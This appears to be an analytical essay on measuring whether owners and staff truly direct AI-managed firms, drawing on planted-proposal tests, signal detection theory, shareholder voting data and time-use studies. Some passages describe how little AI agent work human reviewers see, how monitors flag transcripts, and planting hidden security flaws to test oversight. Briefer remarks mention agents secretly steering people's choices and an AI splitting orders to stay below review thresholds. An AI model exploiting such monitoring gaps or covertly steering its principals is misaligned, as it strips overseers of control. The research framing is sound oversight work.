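In November 2026, the British AI safety company Apollo Research suggested testing staff at the leading AI companies with planted proposals. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect these companies to let AI agents prepare, and eventually make, decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people, then report what share of deliberately flawed AI proposals for those decisions its staff override. A low share could mean that staff are rubber-stamping the AI's proposals.

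The people tested would be employees, but like the owners, they would have formal authority over a choice that an AI has prepared for them. The test may be difficult to run at that level because a company makes few decisions of this size, and a fake proposal to release a model would have to fool people who may know that the model isn't ready.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flaws, such as code with a hidden security hole, throughout the AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This would cover work that never reaches a person. Planting flawed proposals among an owner's messages doesn't cover such work, so it can't show what she would have thought of the decisions the AI makes without asking her.

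### Discernment or a habit of saying no

An owner who rejects every proposal has a catch rate of 100%. An assessor also needs her false-alarm rate, the share of good proposals she rejects, to tell whether she can recognise bad proposals or just rejects proposals regardless of quality.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of psychologists' work on perception and decisions, uses these two rates to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains the distinction. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a bad item from a good one. The criterion is how much evidence someone needs before calling an item bad. In the standard version of the theory,

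d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Here are three invented owners:

| | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to refuse | 15% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
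| Readier to refuse | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Refuses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first two owners are equally good at telling bad proposals from good ones, although the second catches more than three times as many bad ones. The third catches bad proposals at the same rate as the second but can't tell which proposals are bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who make decisions with AI help, and argues that measuring only their performance can hide differences in where they set this threshold.

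Yan's participants refused selectively. Those who had to approve every action rejected about 60% of the unrequested actions and only 6% of those their task required. Treating the group as a single person gives a d′ of about 1.8.

For a firm, the assessor would also have to plant good proposals that clearly fit the owner's stated priorities. Real proposals can't serve this purpose because nobody knows in advance which ones the owner should reject. Similarly, Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms at the airport because screeners had rejected many ordinary bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

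False alarms also change the estimate of congruence. Suppose the tea shop's owner, who overrides 3% of proposals and catches 15% of the planted bad ones, also rejects 2% of the planted good ones. If she rejects those without having understood them, she presumably rejects about 2% of all proposals the same way. Subtracting two percentage points from each rate leaves 1% and 13%, so congruence is 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.92, compared with 0.80 before the correction. The AI was therefore serving her better than the simpler calculation suggested, though she was paying slightly less attention.

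The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers could also have either cause. They may have stopped taking in what the prompts said, or they may have needed more and more evidence before refusing. In Buser's laboratory study, screeners who inspected X-ray images for an hour maintained their sensitivity, but their criterion shifted. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so its results can't distinguish between the two causes.

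d′ is approximate because the standard formula assumes that the evidence varies as much among bad items as among good ones. Buser found that this assumption doesn't hold for X-ray images, and bad business proposals probably vary a lot too.

### How much three catches in 20 can tell

The owner's 15% catch rate could come from three catches in 20 planted proposals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. Even if the 3% override rate were exact, congruence could be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.9. At the lower end, she doesn't want most of what the AI proposes and hardly ever notices, while at the upper end, few proposals are bad and she notices more than a third of those.

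With 15 catches in 100, the interval for the catch rate narrows to between 9% and 24%, which puts congruence between about 0.65 and 0.87. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed a similar number of planted items, roughly 100, for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 items on average.

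Screeners can see that many because they check so many bags. At the European airport, about 3% of the images contained a fictional item. If an owner receives 200 proposals a year and the assessor adds planted ones at a similar rate, she will see about six a year and need more than 16 years to reach 100. The assessor could plant more, but then the owner would spend much of her time reading fakes and would probably notice.

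Small tests can still identify extreme cases. If an owner catches none of 20 planted proposals, her true catch rate is probably below 17%, and if she catches all 20, it is probably above 83%. An assessor could also give many owners one planted proposal each, as Anthropic did with its testers. This would give a good estimate of the group's catch rate but very little information about any one owner.

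### Objections to the test

Pistillo and colleagues accept that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so a general awareness of being watched may not matter much. Knowing that some proposals are fake is different, because it gives people something to look for.

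Regular testing may also make an owner more attentive. People are worse at spotting things that rarely occur, and airports plant fictional weapons partly to counter this. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who thinks more proposals are bad has more reason to investigate them. If so, a catch rate from a long series of tests would describe an owner under regular testing, who might become less attentive once the tests stopped. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly notes that experiments on whether companies can detect sabotage by their own AI measure the capacity for oversight, which may differ from the oversight a company achieves in practice.

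Planted errors may also be too obvious. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the steps of a computer-using agent missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An owner might likewise spot a plan to sell her customers' details but miss a bad renewal clause in a lease. One remedy is to vary the difficulty, as the American airport tests do with their basic, intermediate and advanced levels, though subtler flaws leave more room to argue about whether the owner should have objected. Obvious errors mostly make high scores less trustworthy, since an owner who misses even blatant violations of her own rules is very unlikely to be catching the subtle ones.

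The hardest objection to answer seems to be that an owner can catch errors without setting the firm's direction. She could reject every proposal that breaks her rules and still leave the AI to choose the products, the markets and the pace of growth from the remaining options. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people usually picked the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Like the override rate, the test also gives an owner no credit for setting the firm's goals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

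The test also ends before the firm has to act on the owner's answer. The assessor blocks every planted proposal whatever the owner says, so the owner's catch rate would be the same at a firm whose AI ignored all her vetoes.

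## Does voting show that shareholders have influence?

When a firm has several owners, they exercise much of their formal authority by voting. Delaware's draft gives each AI-managed company a single member, but that member would be another company, whose shareholders might have to vote before their wishes reached the AI. The evidence on voting comes from shareholders in ordinary companies, people who invest through funds, and holders of digital tokens, not from owners of AI-managed firms.

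Voting gives a shareholder influence over a firm only if she casts a vote, she chooses for herself how to vote, her vote can change the result, and the result binds the managers. Turnout measures only whether she cast a vote. A shareholder who votes every time has no influence if she always follows the board's recommendation, in lopsided votes on motions the board may ignore.

Many votes at ordinary companies don't bind anyone. ExxonMobil's shareholders vote every year on executives' pay, but the resolution is only advisory, as the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) states. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs shareholders with roughly a third of the votes cast objected in 2025 to $80 million in retention bonuses for two top executives, and that holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. A board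 may still cut pay after an embarrassing result, so an assessor has to check what the company paid afterwards to find out whether an advisory vote mattered. Likewise, a resolution against discounts at an AI-managed firm would have no effect until somebody changed the AI's instructions and the discounts stopped.

### When one vote can change the result

The size of a holding is a poor guide to voting power. Suppose three people own 40%, 35% and 25% of a firm and decide by simple majority. Any two of them outvote the third, so the owner with 25% has as much power as the owner with 40%. If the holdings are 51%, 48% and 1%, the first owner decides every vote alone, so the owners with 48% and 1% both have no voting power.

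The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often an owner's vote would be decisive. The other two owners can both vote for, both vote against, or split in either direction, which makes four cases. In the first firm, each owner is decisive in the two cases where the others split. In the second, the majority owner is decisive in all four cases and the others in none.

The index treats every combination as equally likely, but among real owners some may be more likely than others. If the owners with 40% and 35% are sisters who always agree, the third owner never decides the outcome. Power also depends on the voting rules. Under a two-thirds rule, the owner with 25% would have no power even if the sisters disagreed, because her votes would not bring either of them up to two thirds. And if only the votes cast count, an owner with 51% who doesn't vote leaves the decision to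 the owner with 48%.

### How many shareholders vote

The most detailed evidence on turnout concerns US retail shareholders, people who invest for their own accounts. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) uses anonymised records, obtained under a confidentiality agreement, from Broadridge, which handles shareholder voting for nearly all US brokers. The records cover 46 million accounts and 17,937 meetings between 2015 and 2017, and include the accounts that didn't vote.

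Retail shareholders voted 32% of the shares they owned, but only 11% of accounts took part in a typical meeting, because people with larger holdings vote more often. Over the three years, about 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted at least once. The 32% figure is more useful for explaining results, while the 11% figure is a better guide to how many owners took part, though only roughly, since one person can have several accounts.

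Turnout has since fallen. In 2025, retail investors voted 28% of their shares, the lowest level in nine years, and institutions voted 76.6%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives an average quorum of 84%, but a quorum includes all shares represented at a meeting, whoever owns them, so this doesn't mean that retail turnout recovered.

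Institutions also vary more than their 76.6% suggests. US mutual funds effectively have to vote, but many other institutional managers don't. *Optional shareholder voting* (2026) uses newly available data on this wider group and finds that only 44% of the managers voted and 33% had a stated policy of not voting, according to Altiorem's summary. Among managers of private wealth, 29% voted, and 62% followed management indiscriminately.

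How people vote is better evidence of judgement than whether they vote. Among retail accounts that voted at annual meetings, 58% supported management on every proposal. Those voters may have been satisfied with management or voting out of habit. But retail voters opposed management more often at companies performing badly, which suggests that at least some were responding to what they knew about the firm.

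Retail shareholders influenced results as a group, although hardly any of them could have changed a result alone. Brav and colleagues recalculated contested votes as if no retail shareholder had taken part. They found that 122 proposals that passed would have failed, and 39 that failed would have passed. Removing the votes of the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, had a similar effect.

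### ExxonMobil's automatic votes

A standing voting instruction can raise turnout without shareholders making any new judgement. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement action if ExxonMobil offered its retail shareholders such an instruction (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program*, 2025). Retail investors held almost 40% of the company but had voted only 25% of those shares at its last annual meeting (BCLP, 2025).

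Shareholders who enrol in ExxonMobil's voting programme instruct the company to vote their shares as its board recommends. The instruction covers either every matter or everything except contested board elections and major deals such as mergers. Participants receive annual reminders and can leave at any time. They can override the automatic vote at any meeting by voting themselves, but they can't give a standing instruction to vote against the board.

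For its meeting on 27 May 2026, ExxonMobil cast all the automatic votes on 8 April, the day it filed its final explanation of the proposals. Participants then had seven weeks to read the explanation and change their votes. The company also promised to give $1 to charity for every retail account that voted, regardless of how much thought went into the vote.

ExxonMobil reported the results in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which covers the last meeting before the programme, and its *Form 8-K* (2026). When clients send no instructions, brokers may vote those clients' shares only on routine matters, such as approving the auditor. The official turnout includes these shares, so the table separates them from shares voted on the election of directors.

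| Percentage of all ExxonMobil shares | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted on directors, including automatic votes | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Voted by brokers on the auditor only | 15.7% | 11.6% |
| Official turnout | 83.9% | 87.8% |

Official turnout rose by about four percentage points, while voting on directors rose by about eight. By 1 March, shareholders had enrolled about 150 million shares in the programme, or 3.6% of the total. Even if none of those owners would otherwise have voted, the programme would explain less than half of the rise in voting on directors. A disputed plan to move ExxonMobil's legal home from New Jersey to Texas was also on the ballot and may have drawn in other voters.

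The Texas plan also gives some idea of how participants act when the programme does not vote for them. The plan counted as a merger, so the programme did not vote the roughly 31 million shares whose owners had excluded mergers. Only about 14 million more shares went unvoted on Texas than on the election of directors, so the owners of at least 17 million of the 31 million shares seem to have voted manually. The estimate is rough because some owners may have sold their shares or left the programme after 1 March. People who exclude mergers are also probably more attentive than those who hand over every decision.

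The automatic votes don't seem to have changed any result. Support for the Texas move was 71.2%, and would have been about 70.0% without the 119 million shares enrolled for all matters. Another proposal, from New York City's comptroller, asked ExxonMobil to offer participants more choices, such as a general policy of voting against management. In the proposal's text, reproduced in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, the comptroller objects that the programme could "inordinately advantage" the board. The programme cast participants' shares against the proposal unless they voted by hand. The proposal received 23.5% of the vote, and leaving out all 150 million enrolled shares would have raised that only to 24.8%.

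ExxonMobil replied in its *Comment on New York City Comptroller's Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026) that the programme makes voting easier without taking away anyone's right to decide. It also argued that the law prevents it from helping shareholders vote against the board's recommendations. Its best evidence may be the figure BCLP cites, that 90% of retail investors had supported the board's recommendations over the previous five years. Many participants would probably have voted the same way by hand.

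But the automatic votes would also have supported the board if it had recommended something those participants disliked. The participants still direct their votes only if they would notice such a recommendation and step in. Turnout doesn't show whether they would, which matters more as such programmes spread. The law firm Davis Polk points out that other companies can set up similar ones.

### Letting fund investors choose a policy

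A mutual fund's adviser votes the fund's shares, and the fund's investors have no right to vote them. BlackRock and Vanguard have let investors in some funds choose from a menu of voting policies, such as following the recommendations of company boards or those of an outside adviser. These menus offer more choice than ExxonMobil's programme, but an investor still settles thousands of later votes with one decision.

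Since mutual funds already vote nearly all their shares, these programmes can barely raise turnout. They can change who decides, but only if investors choose a policy other than the fund's own. Suppose investors with 5% of a fund's money choose a policy, but those with four fifths of that money choose the fund's own. Reported participation could be 5%, although the instructions had changed for only 1% of the shares. Even those shares would often be voted the same way as before, because different policies agree on many routine matters.

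On 2 December 2026 the SEC issued guidance that gives advisers more room to avoid deciding how to vote. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, advisers running index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain or pass the decision to clients. They may also use mirror voting, splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

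An owner who uses mirror voting, which means splitting their votes in the same proportion as everyone else's, keeps turnout high but gives up all influence. Suppose the largest owner does this in the firm with holdings of 40%, 35% and 25%. If the second-largest owner votes for a proposal and the third votes against, 58% of the largest owner's votes go in favour and 42% against, so the proposal passes. The owner with 35% now decides every dispute, although all three owners still vote all their shares.

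### Proxy advisers and AI tools

Many funds buy their voting recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis. *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that more than a quarter of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. If ten funds each own 6% of a company and all follow ISS, then ISS has real authority over 60% of the votes, even though each fund has formal authority over its own.

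Retail shareholders follow ISS's advice much less closely than voters as a whole. In the records that Brav and colleagues studied, shareholder proposals received 36% support from all voters when ISS favoured them and 8% when it opposed them. Retail support was 17% and 14%, respectively. The gap for all voters doesn't prove that ISS changed anybody's mind, since it may recommend what its clients already want. In 2026, results again varied sharply depending on ISS's recommendations, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

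Some of this work is now moving to AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, replaced both advisers with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, according to Fortune. Private Banker International reports that the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. The managers can presumably reject them, so JPMorgan could calculate an override rate, though it would be hard to interpret. It could also plant a few bad recommendations to test whether the managers reject them.

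EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in December that investment advisers stay responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisory firms. But whoever is responsible for a vote may not be the one who decides it. The change from ISS to Proxy IQ may make little difference to the influence of JPMorgan's clients. A recommendation from either can serve them well, but their wishes affect it only if somebody finds out what they are and uses them.

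In-house AI tools could also change how much influence other shareholders have. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes shareholders' voting blocs as fracturing. If large managers stop following the same adviser, close results should become more common, and small shareholders should decide the outcome more often. But if the managers' separate AI tools give similar answers, they will still vote as a bloc, though one that can no longer be identified by a shared adviser.

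### Do funds vote as their investors would?

The best evidence on this comes from people who own both funds and individual shares. *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?* (Zytnick 2022), a draft based on Broadridge's records from 2015 to 2017, compares the votes these people cast on their own shares with those of their funds. It concentrates on environmental and social proposals, because disagreements about a company's purpose depend less than other disagreements on inside knowledge that a fund might have and its investors lack.

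Overall, individuals and funds supported these proposals about equally. But a fund's votes were generally unrelated to the views of its own investors. Some funds almost never supported such proposals and others supported up to about 70% of them, yet the average investor in most funds supported around 30%. Zytnick's 2024 revision reports the same finding, except that people with strong views do tend to choose small funds that advertise environmental and social aims.

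Similar totals can hide this kind of mismatch. Suppose one fund always supports such proposals, another never does, and half the investors in each are in favour. Support is 50% among both funds and investors, but half of the investors are in a fund that votes against their wishes.

Investors do have opinions, so a lack of them doesn't explain the mismatch. A person who voted for one randomly chosen environmental or social proposal was 48 percentage points more likely to support another at a different company the following year. Zytnick suggests that people choose funds by obvious features, such as a label in the name, and don't know how their funds vote. People with more money in a fund matched its votes somewhat better, which fits that explanation.

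These investors may be unusual, since only about 8% of investors in the average fund had voted any shares of their own during the three years. Zytnick's preliminary corrections for this barely changed the estimated support for management, which stayed between 86% and 88%, so non-voters may hold similar views. The study doesn't establish how funds would react if their investors complained, but it does suggest that investing in a fund is poor evidence of agreeing with its votes.

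### Voting with tokens

Some organisations that run on blockchains let holders of a digital token vote on spending and rules. Anyone can see these votes and the number of tokens behind each one. But the records identify accounts rather than people. One person can use twenty accounts, and one exchange account can hold tokens for thousands of customers.

Voting power in these organisations tends to be concentrated. The analytics company Chainalysis examined ten large ones in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Turnout can also be low enough for a determined group to win. In July 2024, holders of Compound, a lending system, voted by about 682,000 tokens to 634,000 to put roughly $24 million under the control of a group linked to the proposal's backers. The votes on both sides made up about 13% of all the tokens.

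Such votes can be more binding than a shareholder resolution, because software may carry out the result without waiting for a manager. But after an outcry over Compound's vote, the group agreed to cancel the transfer in return for consideration of another plan. An assessor who looked only at the vote count would have credited the winners with a result that never took effect.

Token holders can also let a delegate vote for them, and the delegate could be an AI. Turnout might then approach 100% without any holder reading a proposal. Public voting records would make such a delegate easier to check than Proxy IQ, provided holders also recorded what they wanted. An assessor could compare the delegate's votes with a holder's instructions and see whether the votes changed after the instructions did.

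### When not voting makes sense

Low turnout doesn't prove that shareholders are careless. Brav and colleagues use a standard formula from political science, in which the value of voting is

P × B − C + D.

A shareholder has reason to vote if PB + D is greater than C, where P is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is any satisfaction she gets from voting, and C is the cost of voting. The median retail holding in the data was 0.13 millionths of a company. If a proposal would add $100 million to the company's value, a shareholder with that holding would gain $13. If her chance of deciding the result is one in a million, voting is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her, before any satisfaction, which is less than even a minute of her time is worth.

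The formula also predicts that people will vote more when more is at stake, and they do. Retail turnout rose to 46% of shares on mergers and acquisitions. At any given meeting, an account with twice the holding of another was 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote, a large difference given that the average account voted about 8% of the time.

Some shareholders may also not vote because they are content. Their silence counts as consent only if they would have voted had they objected. Higher turnout at badly performing companies suggests that this is true of some shareholders. But retail investors left more than half of their shares unvoted even on mergers, and people often don't vote for reasons other than contentment. Zytnick found that turnout fell by 2.3 percentage points when companies stopped sending people a paper ballot and a telephone number for voting, and sent only a notice with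 a website. It rose by 2.7 points when companies did the reverse. These changes presumably didn't affect how content people were.

Unhappy shareholders can also sell. Brav and colleagues found that retail shareholders who voted against management were more likely to sell their shares afterwards. High support among the remaining owners may therefore mean that the firm follows its owners' wishes, or that owners who disliked its conduct have left. Selling protects the owner from a decision but doesn't reverse it, and the owner of a small AI-managed firm may struggle to find a buyer.

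### What to record

An assessor should record, for each owner and each vote, whether the owner chose by hand, relied on a standing instruction or left the choice to someone else. The record should include when the owner last changed any standing instruction, and whether removing or reversing the owner's vote would have changed the result. The assessor should then track whether the firm acts on the decision.

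Suppose three owners hold 40%, 35% and 25% of an AI-managed firm, and all of them vote on all 12 proposals in a year, so each has a turnout of 100%. But the smallest owner cast nine of her votes through a standing instruction to follow the AI's recommendation. On two of the other three proposals, the other two owners agreed with each other, so her vote could not change those results. She therefore decided only one of the 12 results by judging the proposal herself. If that vote stopped a price rise and prices did not rise, it is good evidence that she had some influence, and her turnout adds almost nothing to that evidence.

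The nine automatic votes may still reflect her wishes, especially if she reviews the instruction often and changes it when she disagrees. The assessor should also record who put each proposal on the ballot. If the AI writes all 12, the owners can reject its plans but can't use a vote to raise anything it left out.

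## How much time must an owner spend to direct a firm?

No fixed number of hours separates an owner who directs a firm from one who only holds title to it. An owner can cast 12 votes in a few minutes, but judging the proposals takes longer. How much longer depends on how many there are, how complicated they are and how much she can safely leave to the manager. A bakery owner who goes abroad for a year might direct the bakery with one phone call, while an owner who insists on approving every order could work full-time and still fall behind.

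### Four measures of time

Reported hours are the hours an owner says she spends on oversight, and logged hours are those recorded by software or in some other way. Time per decision is hours divided by the number of decisions. Response delay is the time between a request or a problem and the owner's answer.

Suppose the tea shop's owner says she oversees her AI manager for five hours a week, but the approval software shows her logged in for three. She may be exaggerating, but the software also doesn't count the hour she spent discussing suppliers with a friend, and it does count the half hour when she left the page open over lunch. Response delay is ambiguous too, because an owner who answers after two days may have thought carefully or may not have opened the message until then.

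The time an owner has for each decision is often more revealing than her total hours. If the AI sends her 2,000 proposals a week and she has three hours to review them, she can spend 5.4 seconds on each. That is enough to read about 20 words, which might do for a $20 refund but not for a lease. If she reviews only the 20 largest, she has nine minutes for each, and the other 1,980 go through unread. She may still decide most of what matters to her if those 20 include the leases, loans and new products, and if the AI doesn't split large orders to keep them off the list.

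Time also limits E, the chance that she is informed about a proposal. If she needs three minutes to understand a typical proposal, she can understand at most 60 of the 2,000 in three hours, so E can't exceed 3%. An override rate of 10% would then suggest that she rejected some proposals without understanding them, or that she needed less than three minutes for each. The 3% is only an upper limit, because she could look at proposals for three hours without understanding any of them.

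Heavy workloads also affect professional reviewers. The proxy adviser ISS makes recommendations on an average of 303 proposals a day between late April and the end of May, compared with 28 a day during the rest of the year. According to *Managing the Workload of the Proxy Season*, ISS makes fewer negative recommendations in the busy weeks, and its recommendations are of lower quality. It seems to spend less time on each proposal and to need a stronger warning sign before it investigates further. As an AI manager sends its owner more proposals, her override rate could fall for the same reasons.

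### How much time index funds have

The most detailed estimates of owners' time concern large investment managers. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) examined the three biggest managers of index funds, which buy the shares in a market index instead of picking companies. Each manager has stewardship staff who monitor companies, vote and talk to executives. Bebchuk and Hirst divided the staff's working days by the number of companies the manager held.

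| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide | 11,246 | 13,225 | 12,191 |
| Person-days a year per company | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Person-days a year per US company, if US companies get 75% of staff time | 2.24 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Person-days a year per $1 billion held in US companies, on the same assumption | 3.97 | 1.58 | 1.79 |

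These figures are generous because Bebchuk and Hirst assumed that staff took no holidays and spent no time on training or administration. They point out that evaluating one company requires reading hundreds of pages a year.

One objection is that most companies don't need much attention, so staff can concentrate on the troubled ones. Another is that staff can use what they learn about executive pay at one company to judge it at hundreds of others. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that neglected companies may have problems short of a crisis, and that good decisions still require details about each company. Other scholars, including Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon, take a more favourable view of index funds' stewardship. Averages can't settle the disagreement, because a manager that spends ten days on one company and none on nine others has the same average as a manager that spends a day on each,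 but may have far more influence over that one company.

Index funds are also a poor guide to how much time a sole owner would spend. In Bebchuk and Hirst's example, better oversight raises the value of a $1 billion holding by 0.1%, or $1 million. A fund manager that charges 1% of assets gains only $10,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on the improvement. A sole owner would have a financial reason to spend up to $1 million.

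### Who opens the documents

The size of a fund's staff suggests how much it could read. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2021) used records of visits to EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, to find out which filings funds opened. The SEC hides the last part of each visitor's internet address, but large investors often own whole blocks of addresses, so the visible part was enough to identify them.

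Iliev and colleagues' 2019 draft covers 89 mutual fund families and 1,565 companies from 2011 to 2017. For each annual meeting, the researchers counted how often a fund family opened the company's proxy statement, which explains the matters up for a vote. They also counted any other filings the family viewed from the same computer that day. They started counting 30 days before the company published the statement and removed visits that looked automated.

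Funds researched only about 11.5% of their holdings this way, according to LeBow College of Business's (2022) summary of the published study. They concentrated on large companies, poor performers and contested votes. In the draft, at most one of the 89 fund families researched the company in 23% of company-years, compared with the 10% expected if each family had spread its research at random. A company in the least-researched 10% one year had a 63% chance of being in the least-researched 20% the next.

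The researchers used the busy meeting season to estimate the effects of this attention. Companies that met in those weeks received 22% fewer views of their proxy statements, mainly because investors had so many other meetings to prepare for. From that drop, the researchers estimated that more research by investors leads companies to cut capital spending by 14.8% and mergers and acquisitions by 19.7%, and to pay more to shareholders. These estimates are valid only if a meeting's timing affects those decisions solely through investors' attention.

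The records miss filings that funds read elsewhere, such as on Bloomberg, and they don't show whether a fund understood what it opened. An AI-managed firm could keep similar records of which documents its owner opens. If she approves a lease without opening it, and the message asking for her approval contained only a one-line summary, she probably didn't know its terms. Opening the lease would be much weaker evidence that she did know them.

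### What managers do when shareholders look away

*Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (Kempf, Manconi and Spalt, 2017) tested whether firms behave differently when their institutional shareholders are distracted. The researchers couldn't observe attention directly, so they inferred it from what else the shareholders owned. Manconi (2016), in an account of the study with the same title, gives the example of two similar companies, one with a shareholder who also owns bank shares. In a banking crisis, that shareholder will probably give the company less attention, although nothing about the company has changed.

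The researchers used unusually large rises and falls in unrelated industries as distractions of this kind. When their measure of distraction was high, companies received fewer questions on earnings calls and institutional investors made fewer shareholder proposals, which suggests the measure worked.

A one-standard-deviation rise in shareholder distraction made a company 29% more likely to make an acquisition. The extra deals were mostly purchases in other lines of business, which can give executives a bigger and safer company to run without benefiting shareholders. Buyers' shares also did worse over the next three years if their shareholders had been distracted when the deal was announced. Chief executives with distracted shareholders were more likely to receive suspiciously well-timed share awards and less likely to lose their jobs after poor results.

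These shareholders seem to have restrained managers by paying attention, even without using a veto. The study doesn't give a minimum number of hours, and the 29% figure may not carry over to AI managers, which might not try to build empires. An assessor could use the same method to compare an AI-managed firm's conduct in ordinary weeks with its conduct while the owner is ill or busy with another business. If the firm spends more freely while she is distracted, her attention probably restrains it the rest of the time. If its conduct doesn't change, the AI may be following her wishes without supervision, or it may have been ignoring them all along.

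### How little of AI agents' work people review

Some of the lowest figures for human review come from companies that develop AI, where the reviewers are staff, not owners. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at these companies review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do internally. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitoring system refers between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions to people. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts produced.

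These shares cover only safety review, so they leave out much of the influence staff have. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. A company could also double the share it reviews by giving agents half as many trivial tasks, without reading another transcript. The shares do show that nobody could supervise this much work by reading it all. Whether the 50 transcripts are enough depends on how well the monitors choose them and how well people judge them, which neither company has publicly tested.

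The report also divides response delay into the time it takes for a monitor to flag a problem, for a person to look at it, and for somebody to fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run did not end until two and a half hours after that. An AI manager that made one decision a minute could make about 170 decisions over all three stages. If an assessor had recorded only when the person opened the alert, the response would have looked almost immediate.

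Delay matters much less if the AI has to wait for an answer. An owner who takes two days to approve a lease still decides whether to sign it, provided the AI can't sign in the meantime. But Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so companies have a strong incentive to let agents carry on without it.

### The 500-hour test in US tax law

US tax law already uses hours to separate active owners from passive ones. Under the rules in IRS *Publication 925*, people generally can't deduct a passive business's losses from their wages or other non-passive income. A business counts as passive for an owner who doesn't "materially participate" in it.

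The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material participation* (2014) gives seven ways an owner can qualify as materially participating in a business. The simplest is to work in it for more than 500 hours a year, or nearly ten hours a week. An owner can also qualify with more than 100 hours if no other individual works more, or with fewer if she does substantially all the work that individuals do. Other ways depend on hours across several businesses, participation in earlier years, or regular, continuous and substantial involvement judged on all the facts.

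The regulation doesn't count time an owner spends reading financial statements or monitoring operations as an investor unless the owner is directly involved in day-to-day management. One of its examples closely resembles an owner who approves an AI's proposals. A partner in a cattle business receives letters from the managing partner about what feed to buy and when to sell the animals. The letters tell him that the decisions are his to make, and he answers a list of questions, but the regulation doesn't treat him as materially participating.

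These tests could produce odd results for AI-managed firms, because several of them compare the owner only with other individuals. The tea shop's owner spends three hours a week on oversight, or 156 hours a year. She fails the 500-hour test, but if the AI does everything else and nobody else works there, she has done more than any other individual. She might therefore qualify, if the tax authorities counted her reviewing as management rather than as an investor's monitoring. If she hired one full-time shop assistant, she would no longer pass the comparison with other individuals, even though her influence over the AI might be the same.

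The tests can also count an owner as active when she directs nothing. The regulation generally counts any work an owner does, in any capacity, so someone who packed tea for 600 hours on the AI's instructions would qualify. It does exclude some work done to pad an owner's hours. In another example, a lawyer who owns part of a football team pays a spouse to work there as a receptionist for 15 hours a week. A spouse's hours normally count, but these don't, because team owners don't customarily do that job and a main purpose of the arrangement is to save tax.

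Owners may prove their hours by any reasonable means, such as appointment books, calendars or written summaries, and don't need daily logs. But the Tax Court won't accept a "ballpark guesstimate" made afterwards, according to the accounting firm WCG's *What are some of the tax court cases for real estate professionals*. In one case, the owners brought three revised logs to trial, and nothing else corroborated their estimates. An assessor of AI-managed firms should be just as wary of hours an owner reconstructs after learning that they matter.

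### Oversight by alarm

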